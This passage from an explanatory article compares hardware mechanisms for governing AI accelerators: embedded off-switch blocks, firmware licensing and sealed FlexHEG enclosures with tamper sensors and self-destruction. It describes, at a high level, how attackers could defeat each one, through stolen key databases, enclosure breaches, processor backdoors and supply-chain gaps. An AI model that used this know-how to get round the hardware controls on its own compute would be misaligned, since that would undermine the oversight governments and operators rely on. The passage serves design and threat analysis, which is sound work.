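- **No public-key cryptography.** The block shares a secret 256-bit key with the authority. This protects against a future quantum computer that could calculate private keys from public ones.
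- **No cryptography at all.** The block stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authority has a copy. Each nonce asks for 50 of them. A hundred licences would reveal up to half the bits, after which Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would take about a year at one attempt per second.

If four designs each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all four had one would be 1 in 100 million. But engineers would have to verify four designs instead of one, and a mistake in any of them could block legitimate use. If each design had a 1 per cent chance of such a mistake, the chance of at least one would be almost 4 per cent. Four designs by the same team, from the same specification, would also be less independent than assumed here.

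Unlike the public-key blocks, the last two kinds of block rely on secrets on the chip. Extracting these secrets would be tedious because an attacker would have to attack each block separately, but the authority would have a database of them all. Someone who stole it could produce valid answers for these blocks on every chip. They would still have to defeat the public-key blocks, unless the authority kept its signing key in the same place.

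Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for protection against glitches and power measurement. This doubt has some basis, since the signature checker alone takes up about 36,000 of the 40,000 transistors. Power measurement isn't a threat to Petrie's main block, which holds no secret, but it is a threat to the blocks that store keys. An H100 has room for larger blocks, though. If protection tripled their size, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1.5 per cent of its transistors, and 1,000 blocks would use 0.15 per cent. The greater difficulty is probably the engineering effort needed to protect such small circuits and prove that they work.

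### One processor in a sealed box

In their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would put the accelerator and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a separate security processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor, which could check licences, count operations, encrypt the links to other chips and block a job that broke the rules. A quorum of governments or other parties would have to sign any change to the processor's firmware.

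Ansari considers one processor easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but the protection then depends entirely on the enclosure. Its walls could contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts or drills it. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery would keep the sensors running while the device is unplugged.

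When the sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its keys, so it can no longer sign false attestations. Erasing the keys doesn't stop an owner who only wants the computing power. Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypting something that the accelerator needs, such as its firmware, with a key that is erased when someone opens the enclosure. But an attacker who obtained one readable copy of that firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee at the manufacturer, could use it to unlock all of their devices, so the enclosure would not protect against a class break.

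Destroying the accelerator avoids this problem. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, or the device could set thousands of antifuses scattered across the chip. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when an electrical pulse ignites it. If false alarms destroyed one in 1,000 devices each year, the owner of 100,000 accelerators worth $40,000 each would lose about $4 million of hardware annually. An attacker who found a way to trigger self-destruction remotely could do far more damage.

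IBM and Private Machines sell small security devices with the highest American certification for tamper resistance, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. But these devices produce much less heat than an AI accelerator. A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and every opening for cooling air or liquid could let in a tool. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures but can't estimate the cost per device, which matters most for a large fleet.

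The size of the enclosure also affects the attacker's cost per accelerator. A sealed rack is easier to develop than a sealed chip, but opening it gives the attacker access to everything inside. If a breach cost $100,000, it would add $100,000 per accelerator if each had its own enclosure, but only about $1,400 per accelerator in a rack of 72. Larger enclosures are also harder to maintain, because each is more likely to contain a part that fails.

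FlexHEG could guard against common-mode failure by running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority vote. If each processor had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a usable backdoor, the chance that at least two did would be 2.8 per cent. The vote does not protect against a mistake in the instructions, because all three processors would make the same mistake.

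Aarne and Petrie also consider having rival groups of countries each supply a processor. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither group could use a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent of the system's cost to 10 per cent. For 50,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, that would be an increase from about $100 million to $200 million. The design would also let either group's processor shut the device down.

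A separate security processor also creates a gap in the supply chain, because someone who stole accelerators before they were sealed in with their security processors would have chips with no restrictions. Petrie and colleagues suggest cryptographically pairing each accelerator with one security processor, so that the accelerator won't run without it. Petrie's embedded blocks don't have this gap, because they are already part of the accelerator when it leaves the chip factory.

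| | Firmware licensing | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Existing processors on or near the chip | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Thousands of circuits in the accelerator |
| Earliest use | Within a year, by Petrie's estimate | After several years of development | In a future chip design |
| Physical attack on one chip | Possibly one well-timed fault | Opening the enclosure without triggering its response | Defeating most or all of the blocks |
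| What could defeat every chip | The maker's signing key or a flaw in signed firmware | Enough of the update keys or a flaw in the shared firmware | The authority's signing key or a flaw common to all blocks |
| Repair after sale | New firmware | New firmware | None for the blocks themselves |

To make repairs, the maker needs a key that can change the rules, and a thief who stole that key could change them too. The embedded off-switch has no such update key, but a mistake in its circuits is permanent. A maker could combine the designs by using firmware for rules that are likely to change and fixed circuits for a basic licence check. An attacker who broke the firmware would then still need licences. Petrie also lists secure enclosures among the possible defences for the embedded blocks. A physical attacker would then have to defeat both the enclosure and the blocks.

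### Heim's caution and the limits of hardware

Supporters of these mechanisms generally don't claim that the mechanisms could work alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favours firmware that makes smuggled chips less useful, but calls it a supplement to export controls and says such features "are not intended to achieve perfect security". That standard is reasonable against smugglers, since disabling even half of their chips would hurt their business, but it is too low for a treaty under which one class break could remove the restrictions on all of a state's chips.

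According to Ansari, compute governance researcher Lennart Heim and his colleagues judged that trusted execution environments could not yet verify a workload in detail unless someone looked directly at the customer's code or data, though they thought the technology was getting closer. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield also warned that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that central control could entrench existing inequalities of power. Better security doesn't address the concern about central control, because an off-switch that is harder to defeat gives more power to whoever signs the licences.

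Aarne and Petrie would keep a registry of chips and inspect random samples for tampering, even with FlexHEG. They say an authority could do without the registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism could block every violation by itself, and nobody could break the rules with ungoverned chips. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when governments first came to depend on the system.
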